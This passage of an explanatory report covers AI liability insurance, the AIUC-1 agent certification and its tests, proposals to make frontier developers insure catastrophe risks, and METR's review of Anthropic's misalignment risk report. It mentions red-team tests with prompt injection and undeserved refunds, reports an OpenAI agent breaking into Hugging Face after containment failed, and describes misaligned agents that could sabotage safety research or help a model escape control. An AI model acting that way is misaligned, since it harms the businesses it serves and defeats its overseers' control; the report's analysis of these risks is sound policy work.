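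In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect worries about AI's insurability to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that policies silent on AI already cover liability for it, and they expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, which became a $16.6 billion business in the United States. CSIS counters that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that cyber insurers never learned to check their customers' security properly. Both sides may be right, since a large market could still do little for safety. The claim that insurers are withdrawing from AI is mostly a forecast for now, because it depends on how many of them use the exclusion forms they have filed. Competition may restrain them, since customers can move to an insurer that leaves the exclusion out.

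### What would bring insurers back

Insurers and their critics largely agree on what evidence is missing. A July 2026 report whose 37 co-authors included staff of the insurers QBE and Generali recommended a shared, anonymous database of AI incidents, which would help insurers estimate how often failures happen and what they cost. Underwriters also need to know which models a customer uses, how it uses them, and whether it has put its written safeguards into practice. Beazley, a Lloyd's insurer, already asks structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. Insuraviews expects some future exclusions to make exceptions for AI use that the customer has disclosed and an outsider can audit. Such exceptions would reverse the bad incentive about records, because the hardware chain would need its logs to qualify.

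Some established insurers already sell affirmative cover, which explicitly covers AI losses. Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the system performs worse. Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and then insured it this way. The method suits systems with countable errors, but a chatbot that answers open-ended safety questions has no obvious error rate.

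The small-business policy from HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary, is closer to what the hardware chain would need. HSB presents it as an answer to the ISO exclusions, and it covers the same three kinds of injury and damage that CG 40 47 excludes. Other insurers add it to their own policies, subject to regulators' approval, so a business cannot buy it directly from HSB. In August, Trades Coverage still found no replacement for the excluded cover among "admitted" products (those from state-licensed insurers that use approved forms).

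AXA XL added generative AI cover to a cyber policy in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, which leaves out a shop that uses ChatGPT. CFC, a specialist insurer, wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026. Standalone policies, including those from start-ups, have limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS. The largest limit would easily cover the poisoned customer's claim, but not the claims from a defect that injured thousands of people.

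Affirmative cover does not always involve much checking. Before its launch, Testudo promised customers that it would not carry out "invasive, time-consuming audits". Other companies, including one that insures AI agents, require an outside audit as a condition of the policy. The need for affirmative cover may grow, because Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was also working on exclusions for agents.

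## AIUC-1: a standard, an audit and an insurance policy for AI agents

One seller of affirmative cover, an American start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), does check the AI first. It writes a safety standard for AI agents, tests agents against it and arranges insurance for those that pass. AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of the AI developer Anthropic, and another founder came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026).

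AIUC ties the price and availability of cover to the audit results, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. This resembles Hartford's approach to boilers.

### What the standard requires

The AIUC-1 standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. AIUC revises it every quarter. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements, some of them optional. AIUC submitted the text with its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

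A shop might use an AI customer service agent that can issue refunds. The agent pays a refund through a "tool call", an instruction to another program, in this case the payment system. Three of the requirements would apply to this agent as follows.

| Requirement | Core controls | Optional controls |
|---|---|---|
| D003: restrict unsafe tool calls | Allow only approved functions, limit the rate and value of transactions, log every call | A person approves sensitive actions |
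| D004: test tool calls | Outside experts test at least every three months whether the agent takes unauthorised actions | None |
| E015: keep logs | Record inputs, processing steps and outputs, and store them securely | Record the full chain of actions, including human approvals; make the logs tamper-evident |

The transaction limits are particularly useful to an underwriter. If the agent can pay at most $200 per refund and 50 refunds a day, and the shop would notice a problem within three days, wrong refunds can cost at most $30,000. The underwriter can't calculate a maximum loss this way for an agent that reads a customer's medical details to a stranger.

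The optional controls under E015 would matter in a disputed claim. Without them, the log might record that the agent paid a refund but not who approved it, and the shop could have altered the entry. In the same submission, AIUC advises banks to rely on records of actions and approvals and to treat a model's written account of its reasoning as unverified. Oddly, AIUC's own standard makes the fullest version of those records optional.

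For the most extreme harms, AIUC-1 relies on test results from the company that developed the underlying model. These results are the core control in requirement F002, which covers misuse of an agent to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

### Who tests, audits, certifies and pays

An outside firm audits the company's policies and controls. AIUC accredits these firms itself. The first was the American firm Schellman, and the British certifier BSI now offers the audit too (BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, a provisionally accredited firm.

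AIUC tests the agent. In VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents*, Kvist says testers try thousands of times to make a customer service agent pay undeserved refunds, say something racist or leak another customer's data. AIUC then reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. Schellman also describes this division of work. The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats its tests every quarter.

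AIUC designs the cover, sets the price and commits an established insurer to the policy, and the insurer pays the claims. AIUC is not a licensed insurer itself, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), which cites media reports and names Beazley as one of the insurers. Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so it has an interest in the subject.

### The ElevenLabs certificate and policy

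In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, became the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Munich Re had been insuring AI performance since 2018, so the headline of TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) is an overstatement. Most public information about the certificate and the policy comes from AIUC and ElevenLabs.

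ElevenLabs runs a platform on which other businesses build voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling. Its certificate does not cover all of these agents, which it says number more than three million. The company says agents built on the platform are up to 75 per cent of the way to certification, and customers can apply to complete it. One customer obtained a certificate in four weeks for an agent that answers property enquiries.

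The remaining 25 per cent could include much of the risk, because the customer writes the agent's instructions, connects it to databases and decides what it may do. A letting agency might give its voice agent access to every applicant's bank details when it needs only their names and viewing times. AIUC makes a similar point to the Financial Stability Board, arguing that a supplier's certificate does not show that a bank has set up the product safely.

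AIUC ran ElevenLabs' agents through 5,835 tests, which were modelled on documented failures of real AI systems and covered 14 risk categories. The tests included prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent instructions that override its operator's. ElevenLabs reports that the tests confirmed its agents' robustness, but its announcement doesn't include the number of failures or the pass mark.

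If the agents passed all 5,835 tests, the rule of three would put the 95 per cent upper bound on their failure rate at 3 ÷ 5,835, or about one in 1,900 attacks. For a single category, which has about 417 tests on average, the bound would be weaker, at one in 139. Both figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble the attacks the agents will meet. Mindgard explains that AIUC's total of more than 5,000 scenarios includes many versions of the same attack, such as one prompt injection in several languages, so the tests provide less information than the same number of independent tests would. A determined attacker will also keep trying until an attack works.

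The policy covers financial loss from data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Kvist. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* adds that the policy applies to agents ElevenLabs' customers deploy. It is not clear whether a customer's agent needs its own certificate to be covered. ElevenLabs has not disclosed the insurer, the premium or the limit. AIUC claimed at its launch that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, but ElevenLabs may have bought much less coverage.

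If the letting agency's voice agent read out an applicant's bank details, the agency could blame ElevenLabs because its platform didn't block the leak. ElevenLabs could reply that the agency should never have given the voice agent those details. AIUC expects such disputes, including over which company's policy has to pay, according to *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* in Insurance Business.

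### When the agent or its model changes

Suppose ElevenLabs replaces the language model behind its agents a week after a quarterly test. Under requirement E004, a certified company must decide in advance which changes need formal approval and who approves them. AIUC's list of such changes includes a new model, major changes to the agent's standing instructions, and anything that changes the agent's test performance by about 10 per cent. Under requirement C002, the company must then test the changed system before releasing it.

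The company runs those tests itself, so AIUC might not test the new version for almost three months. ChestLink's manufacturer, by contrast, needs its notified body's approval first. But an agent may change every few weeks, and a full outside review each time could cost more than it is worth. AIUC advises banks to reassess only the parts of a system that a change affects. Its long list of changes that should prompt a reassessment includes new tools, higher spending limits and longer memory. AIUC-1 itself does not require an outside retest after each such change.

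Mindgard also notes that AIUC has published no procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test. The company behind the agent might get time to fix the fault, or it might lose its certificate immediately. The wording of the policy determines whether the company would still be insured until it fixes the fault, and a business relying on the agent would want to know that before signing a contract.

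### A certificate for the organisation

Some insurers use a different kind of certificate, based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The standard covers leadership, policies, risk assessments, operational controls, monitoring and improvement. More than 200 organisations had obtained certificates by December 2025, according to Armilla's *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* (2025).

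Like TÜV SÜD's audit of how Waymo writes its safety cases, an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines a company's processes. The auditor can confirm that the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility and investigates incidents without finding out how often its agent invents a refund policy, so two companies with the same certificate could have agents with very different error rates.

An underwriter can still use the certificate as evidence that the company tests each new version of its agent and corrects faults. That evidence gives some idea of how later versions will behave, whereas a test score describes only the version tested. The difference matters because a policy usually lasts a year, and the company will probably change its agent many times in that year.

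Armilla, which sells AI liability insurance on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, therefore combines an audit of the organisation with technical evaluations of how the AI performs when deciding whether to offer cover and on what terms. A separate firm, A-LIGN, carries out the audit against ISO/IEC 42001. Certified customers may qualify for better terms, but Armilla's article doesn't give the size of any discount or show that certified companies have fewer claims.

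Armilla's policy covers third-party losses from model errors and agents' mistakes, among other things (Armilla). In January 2026, while other insurers were adding AI exclusions, Armilla raised its maximum limit to $25 million per organisation (Armilla, 2026). Armilla also benefits when customers obtain certificates and buy policies, but it does not issue the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate it relies on.

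### The conflict of interest

AIUC issues the certificate itself, which the security specialist Lenny Zeltser considers the most serious question about its model. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he points out that the same company writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that they make possible. Zack Korman, a security researcher, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC could lose both a certification customer and an insurance customer if it tests strictly.

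Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Developers also pay for many other kinds of AI verification, so this part of the problem is not unique to AIUC.

Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the developer decides which system to certify and with which tools and data. (AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board does propose a definition, for the board's glossary.) Zeltser adds that the developer chooses its auditor, and that auditors who want repeat business have a reason to promise a quick and easy audit. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, model version and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

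AIUC also helps developers pass. Its staff first look for gaps in a company's controls and then work with the company to close them, according to Schellman's June 2026 guide for the Cloud Security Alliance. The process typically takes four to eight weeks. This help probably makes agents safer, much as Hartford's inspectors improved safety by telling owners what to repair. But AIUC's staff then have to judge controls that their colleagues helped design. For this reason, EU law forbids notified bodies from advising the manufacturers they assess.

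AIUC discloses in its submission that it gains when companies adopt outside assurance. It also warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods could create "correlated false confidence". That risk applies to AIUC's own certification, because every certified agent built on a popular model could share a weakness that AIUC's tests missed.

### How much AIUC loses when an agent fails

The founders reply that AIUC loses money when certified agents cause losses, so it has a reason to test them properly. Kvist told VentureBeat that an insurer will lose customers to a cheaper rival if it exaggerates a risk, and will have to pay the claims and may go out of business if it understates one.

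AIUC mostly does not pay the claims, so that argument applies better to the insurer that does. According to Mindgard, AIUC's insurance income is a commission on premiums, possibly with a further commission when the insurer's losses are low. AIUC has not published the terms, but invented figures show how such a contract could work.

Suppose AIUC arranges 100 policies with premiums of $100,000 each. It keeps 20 per cent of the premiums, or $2 million, and receives a $500,000 bonus if the year's claims stay below $5 million. If one agent then causes a $10 million loss, the insurer pays all of it and AIUC loses its bonus, which equals 5 per cent of the loss. If a second agent causes another $10 million loss that year, AIUC loses nothing more.

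The more important effect is on the decision to certify. Insuring a doubtful agent with, say, a 2 per cent chance of causing a $10 million loss would bring AIUC $20,000 in commission and reduce its expected bonus by $10,000 (2 per cent of $500,000). AIUC would gain $10,000 on average, before any fee for the certificate. The insurer would receive $80,000 after commission and could expect to pay $200,000 in claims. If AIUC had to pay a tenth of every claim itself, its expected cost would rise to $30,000, more than its commission.

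These figures leave out AIUC's future business. An insurer that lost money on certified agents could stop backing AIUC, and without insurers AIUC would have no policies to sell. That risk is probably a stronger incentive than the bonus. But rating agencies and financial auditors also had reputations to protect, and some still approved bad investments and false accounts. An insurer is in a better position than the investors who relied on credit ratings, because it can demand AIUC's test results and refuse risks it dislikes.

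Businesses that rely on the certificate alone have less protection. Mindgard describes the insurance as a separate product that companies may buy after certification. If a certified agent has no insurance through AIUC, AIUC loses no commission when the agent fails, so the founders' reply depends entirely on AIUC's concern for its reputation.

### What claims could show

No claims figures for certified agents appear to be public. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, describes stand-alone AI policies as "nascent" and reports that insurers are still concentrating on gathering data. Some of the losses people cite are poor guides to the risk that a company's own AI agent will fail. Insurance Business mentions Arup, a British engineering firm that lost about $25 million in 2024, but criminals using deepfakes caused that loss.

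Few claims would not be enough to show that certification works, because careful developers are more likely to seek a certificate and their agents might have caused few losses without one. A useful comparison would match certified and uncertified agents that do similar work with similar powers. It would also measure losses per transaction or per dollar handled, because an agent that answers ten calls a day has fewer chances to fail than one that answers ten thousand.

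The comparison would need many agents. If certification cut the share of agents that cause a claim each year from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 agents in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Rival insurers might be able to supply the uncertified group. In November 2026, for example, Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use agents (Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

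Near misses would provide evidence sooner, because they are more common than claims. AIUC has proposed that financial firms classify incidents and near misses in a common way, recording what failed, how long the failure went unnoticed and which control limited the damage. With these records, an insurer could check whether agents that failed more of AIUC's simulated attacks later had more incidents and near misses in real use. If they did not, AIUC's test scores would be a poor basis for setting premiums.

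## The proposal to require catastrophe insurance from frontier developers

AIUC says its policies for agents cover losses of up to $50 million. Some legal scholars want the law to make frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, carry far larger policies. One reason is that such a company could cause more damage than it can pay for, which makes it "judgment-proof". Because it would pay for only part of the damage, it may take too little care to prevent an accident.

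In an invented example, a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss. A precaution that costs $200 million a year would halve that chance. Society's expected loss would fall by half a per cent of $50 billion, or $250 million a year, so the precaution is worth its cost. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by just $50 million a year, and it declines to spend the $200 million.

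Suppose the law then requires the developer to insure the whole $50 billion. If we ignore the insurer's costs and profit, the result depends on whether the premium falls if the developer takes the precaution.

| | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100 million expected loss | $50 million expected loss | $50 million |
| Full cover, priced on the observed risk | $500 million premium | $250 million premium | $250 million |
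| Full cover, at a price that ignores the precaution | $500 million premium | $500 million premium | Nothing |

The developer spends the $200 million only if the insurer bases the premium on the risk it observes. If the premium is the same with or without the precaution, the developer has even less reason to take it than without insurance, because the insurer now bears the loss. The insurer must cut the premium by more than $200 million to change the developer's decision, so it must recognise more than four-fifths of the true reduction in risk. It needs good evidence that the precaution is in place and works to justify that cut.

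The developer would not choose to buy this policy, because it would pay $500 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. The proposals therefore require developers to buy insurance.

### What cover developers have now

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one source said the true figure was much lower. According to Insurance Journal's summary, everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that this fell far short of the potential losses from a series of multibillion-dollar claims. The full $300 million would cover 0.6 per cent of the $50 billion loss in the example. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money instead, and had discussed creating a captive, which is an insurer owned by the business it insures. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* puts the investor funds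 available to OpenAI at roughly $60 billion.

Anthropic was using some of its own money to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, though EconoFact notes that it was unclear how much. A year later, the company's IPO prospectus disclosed that insurance had not fully covered the settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic also disclosed that it had given unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses.

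Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports. It adds that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list remote risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast.

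According to Trout, developers' ordinary policies probably cover most of the small losses seen so far. These policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which could account for much of the damage in an AI catastrophe.

Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the company. Trout tests them against a $20 billion liability, which he considers the most that commercial insurers could cover for one business. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay. Several start-ups could not, and smaller companies can run out of money much sooner, as Character.AI did in October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to classify, because they might have raised the money from investors or collapsed because investors were scared off. These judgements are based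 on 2025 figures, and OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a great deal since.

Trout had earlier argued that the industry's main problem was judgment-proofness, meaning that developers could not pay for all the harm they might cause. He was surprised to conclude that other problems matter more. For example, he thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times.

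### Trout's model

Trout works for AIUC, which would probably gain from greater demand for AI insurance, although it did not fund the research. His model begins with the care a developer would take under liability law and market pressure alone. Distortions push that care below the level best for society. Insurance then lowers it further, through moral hazard, unless the insurer does enough to prevent losses. The distortions matter because insurers have little room to improve the conduct of a company that already takes the right amount of care.

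Trout finds several distortions among frontier developers besides judgment-proofness:

- Companies race for market share, and some of their leaders believe that whoever wins will shape humanity's future.
- Safety research costs money at the start, and rivals can then copy the results, so each company does too little of it.
- One company's accident could turn the public against all of them, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did for American reactor operators. A company that cuts corners bears only part of that cost.
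- Founders of start-ups tend to be overconfident. The company willing to build the most powerful system fastest may also be the one that most underestimates the danger.

These distortions are worst for rare disasters that harm outsiders. A customer who keeps getting bad answers can switch suppliers, but someone who loses power after an AI-assisted attack may never have dealt with the developer. Trout therefore sees little reason to make insurance compulsory for small, frequent product failures.

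Whether insurers would reduce the risk depends on the kind of cover and the kind of insurer. Insurance staff told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. An insurer can learn the right price for small policies from claims, but it cannot do that with a risk that might bankrupt it. Specialists reduce risk better than general insurers, and mutuals (insurers owned by their customers) do better still, because the customers keep what they save by preventing losses. Studies of pollution insurance fit this account. Cover for small, frequent pollution had little benefit or made matters worse, while cover for catastrophic risks such as leaking storage tanks appeared to reduce them.

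The law also has to make developers liable for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group that without liability, insurance probably would not make companies bear the cost of that harm. Trout adds that liability should be clear and strict, meaning victims need not prove carelessness. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to help its customer win lawsuits than to prevent accidents.

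### A narrow, deep mandate

Trout's proposed mandate would apply only to a few developers at the frontier and to named catastrophic risks. It would require coverage limits of about $2 billion or more, with no exclusions for infrastructure failures or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. It would also bar "pure" captives, which insure only their parent company. Otherwise the largest developers would insure themselves, and nobody outside the company would have money at stake in judging its safety.

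He contrasts this with a broad mandate that covers many companies and many kinds of harm, with limits of around $100 million. Insurers would compete for that business and give each customer little attention. They would also exclude catastrophes if the law let them.

Few insurers would want to sell the catastrophe insurance Trout proposes. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects cover of up to a few hundred million dollars to cost 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year, compared with a typical 0.05 to 0.5 per cent for cyber insurance. Insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. He therefore argues that the government should encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if the developers do not.

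A mutual insurer seems financially possible. If five developers each needed $2 billion of cover, one full loss would cost each member $400 million. Getting competitors to show each other their security weaknesses would be harder, as would stopping them from agreeing on lenient standards. Trout relies partly on a rule that the insurer must hold a high financial strength rating, which would discourage it from charging its owners too little.

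The $2 billion minimum is low for the proposal's purpose. In the opening example, a $2 billion policy on top of the developer's own $10 billion would raise the yearly saving from the precaution to only $60 million. The insurer's expected claims would fall by just $10 million, so it would have little financial reason to insist on a $200 million precaution. A mutual might still insist on it, because its members would also suffer from the public reaction to a disaster. Trout's case for a mutual therefore depends heavily on the members taking that shared danger seriously before an accident.

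### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build nuclear power stations without affordable insurance, and insurers had never seen a commercial reactor accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, specified who would be liable, and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers responded by forming the pool now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). In 1975 Congress added a second layer of coverage, which requires every reactor operator to contribute after a major accident at any plant.

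ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those it considers riskier. The surcharges correlate with the government regulator's findings and with an industry safety index that is usually private. This resembles the second row of the table, where the insurer bases the price on what it observes.

The insurers also put the risk higher than the government's experts did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while the latest government-commissioned estimate was once in 20,000. Trout reports that a 1992 analysis of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But at the insurers' rate, 100 reactors running for 45 years would have about 11 such accidents, and no American commercial reactor has had a core meltdown since 1979. Reactors may have become much safer, or the insurers may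 have been too pessimistic.

Sceptics point out that Three Mile Island happened while ANI was insuring the industry. Operators formed a mutual insurer and an effective self-policing body only after that accident. The self-policing body went on to do things few insurers would attempt, such as getting two senior executives at a plant owner dismissed by passing damaging information to the regulator. Trout hopes a mandate could get AI developers to cooperate in this way without an accident first.

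Even in nuclear power, private insurers have limited what they risk. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has not substantially increased its inflation-adjusted maximum cover since 1957.

### Cyber insurance and the sceptics

Supporters and critics draw opposite lessons from cyber insurance. Trout looks at loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. In 2017 the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks caused more than $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and loss ratios later returned to normal. He concludes that insurers priced the overall risk fairly well, helped by many policy exclusions.

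In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) think cyber insurance mostly did not make customers safer, and they identify problems at each stage.

Cyber insurers lacked data because the law required companies to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, so many companies kept quiet. Attackers also changed their methods, and a wave of ransomware that insurers had not foreseen led them to double or triple many customers' premiums. With AI, insurers may have no visible incident to count, because if a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim and the insurer may never find out that a model was involved.

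Insurers then struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. Most relied on questionnaires, which could show that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. More thorough checks annoyed customers and brokers, who could go elsewhere. Premiums therefore depended mainly on revenue and sector, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. This problem is listed in the third row of the table.

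Insurers also did not know which precautions to demand. They should have been able to learn this from their claims files, but the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes preferred not to record which safeguards were in place, in case the victims' lawyers obtained the record. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers will similarly help customers limit their liability rather than their risk. They expect insurance to work better for driverless cars, whose crashes are frequent and hard to hide.

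Schwarcz had made a more general case with Kenneth Abraham in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Trout reports their argument that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can charge less because it didn't pay for the improvement. They also argue that a deductible is not really a tool of insurance, because it works by leaving part of the loss uninsured. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, and that specialised insurers can be good at it, but they doubt that this is common enough to rely on.

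Trout's own examples of failure support them. Researchers have found that insurers that cover company directors often do little to prevent misconduct, and that those that cover employment claims concentrate on teaching employers how to avoid lawsuits.

Tech Policy Press credits cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard, so that users need a second proof of identity to log in. In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout argues that once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains from any reduction in risk. He also thinks even crude pricing has some value. A premium based on the scale of a developer's operations would not reward any particular precaution, but it would make rapid expansion more expensive, and he believes competition is driving companies to expand too fast.

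The mandate would remove some of the conditions that weakened cyber insurers. A specialist insurer with a handful of customers could inspect them closely, and customers who had no other insurer could not leave to avoid an inspection. Abraham and Schwarcz's point about rivals also applies much less when there are no rivals. But a monopoly insurer would not know which precautions prevent an AI catastrophe, and the sceptics' case remains strong on that point. According to an opinion article in Fortune (2026), nobody outside the frontier companies can yet reliably distinguish excellent safety practices from mediocre ones.

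Schwarcz and Wolff would start by requiring developers to report risks and incidents, a requirement California adopted for large developers in 2025. The reports would also help insurers, so this approach is compatible with a later insurance mandate.

### Pricing without a loss history

Insurers have often covered new risks that had no history of claims. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) cites satellite launches and nuclear reactors. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to cover the loss, even if it doesn't know the exact probability of a disaster. It can charge more when it understands the risk less, which gives developers a reason to let it examine the risk.

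Such prices can still be badly wrong. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them about $32.5 billion. They then withdrew cover or raised prices steeply, and the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout infers from several such cases that insurers price dangers fairly well once they have thought of them, even with little data, but fail with dangers they have not imagined. He therefore proposes that the insurer search systematically for new threats. Governments did not foresee the attacks either, so the insurers' failure is not a reason to prefer governments.

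### Insurers in place of hired verifiers

In an essay, Weil, a law professor, proposes compulsory insurance as an alternative to verifiers whom developers choose and pay. The Institute for Law & AI, where Weil is a senior fellow, republished the essay. An insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay the claims, unlike a verifier that depends on repeat business. The insurer could still hire the same specialists, but they would then answer to a company that loses money if they are wrong.

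Supporters of developer-paid verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests products at manufacturers' expense and has kept its reputation. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who bore the cost of its mistakes while it built that reputation. Manufacturers can pay for the tests today because the people who buy a toaster are mostly the people it might burn, so they want an honest test, but many victims of an AI disaster would not be the developer's customers.

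Policies would cover a developer's whole business for a year, so the insurer would not need a new contract for each model. A major training run, a decision to release a model's weights, or capabilities beyond those already tested would trigger a new assessment. The plan is stricter here than AIUC-1, which does not require an outside retest after each major change.

Weil argues that the government would need no expertise in AI, because it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. This seems too optimistic, because officials would need some idea of how large an AI disaster might be to decide how much cover to require or judge whether an insurer could survive one. They would still have less to judge than if they approved each model themselves.

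Weil and Trout differ on what the insurance is for. Trout wants it to focus attention on catastrophes, while Weil aims at losses that private capital can pay and concedes that the most extreme risks are unlikely to affect the premium. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe is judgment-proof too, so it has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks they do not price.

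### Losses beyond insurers' capital

The opening example assumed a $50 billion policy, which nobody sells. If the developer instead buys Trout's maximum of $20 billion, and the policy pays first, the policy and the developer's own $10 billion put a total of $30 billion at stake. The precaution then saves $100 million in premiums and $50 million in the developer's expected losses. The developer still declines to take it, because the $150 million saved is less than the $200 million cost.

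The government could insure the remaining $20 billion. If it charged nothing, the developer's decision would not change. If it charged a premium that reflected the precaution, the developer would save another $100 million, or $250 million in total, and would take the precaution. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory scheme of this kind for developers whose models exceed a certain amount of computing power. The government would need the same evidence as a private insurer, and it would have to resist pressure to keep the price low for a favoured industry.

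Investors could provide some of the money through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how investors would place money in a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but would risk losing their money if a defined catastrophe occurred. Defining the catastrophe is difficult because the payout from a bond with a simple trigger may not match the actual losses. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, cite the 2024 CrowdStrike software failure as an example of this mismatch.

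A law could also make all frontier developers share the cost of a disaster that any one of them causes, as American reactor operators must. Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, while the company can still pay. Suppose the developer in the example has a 10 per cent yearly chance of a near miss, ten times its chance of a catastrophe, and the precaution halves both. Damages of $4 billion for each near miss would add $200 million to the $50 million that the precaution was already worth to the developer, giving it the full incentive without insurance. But a court would have to estimate how close the disaster came and how large it would have been, and the developer would have a strong reason to hide near misses.

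Even these arrangements have limits. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, while American property and liability insurers together have around $1.1 trillion in spare capital for all the risks they cover. In Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Any realistic damages award would bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, so further deaths would make no difference to its finances. Compensation also cannot replace the people who died, though it can support their families. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, and Trout accepts that governments are also judgment-proof against that risk.

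Trout and Weil reply that measures against smaller disasters also make the largest ones less likely. Weil's examples are protecting models from theft, containing them during tests and watching what agents do. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face after its containment failed, and a far worse accident could begin the same way. This is a good argument for precautions that prevent both small and large losses, but it does not cover those that mainly prevent uninsurable losses, such as delaying a profitable model because it might later escape human control. An insurer whose losses are capped at $20 billion has little financial reason to demand that delay, so a government that wanted it would have to require it directly.

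## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A government that wanted to delay a model because it might escape human control would need someone to judge how likely an escape was. METR, the Californian nonprofit where one of AIUC's founders used to work, has published several such judgements since October 2025.

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. A misaligned chatbot might only flatter its users, but a misaligned agent with access to Anthropic's own systems could sabotage safety research or help a later model escape control.

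### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic made the claim in a 186-page document in August. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the rating had worsened from "very low" in the previous edition to "low".

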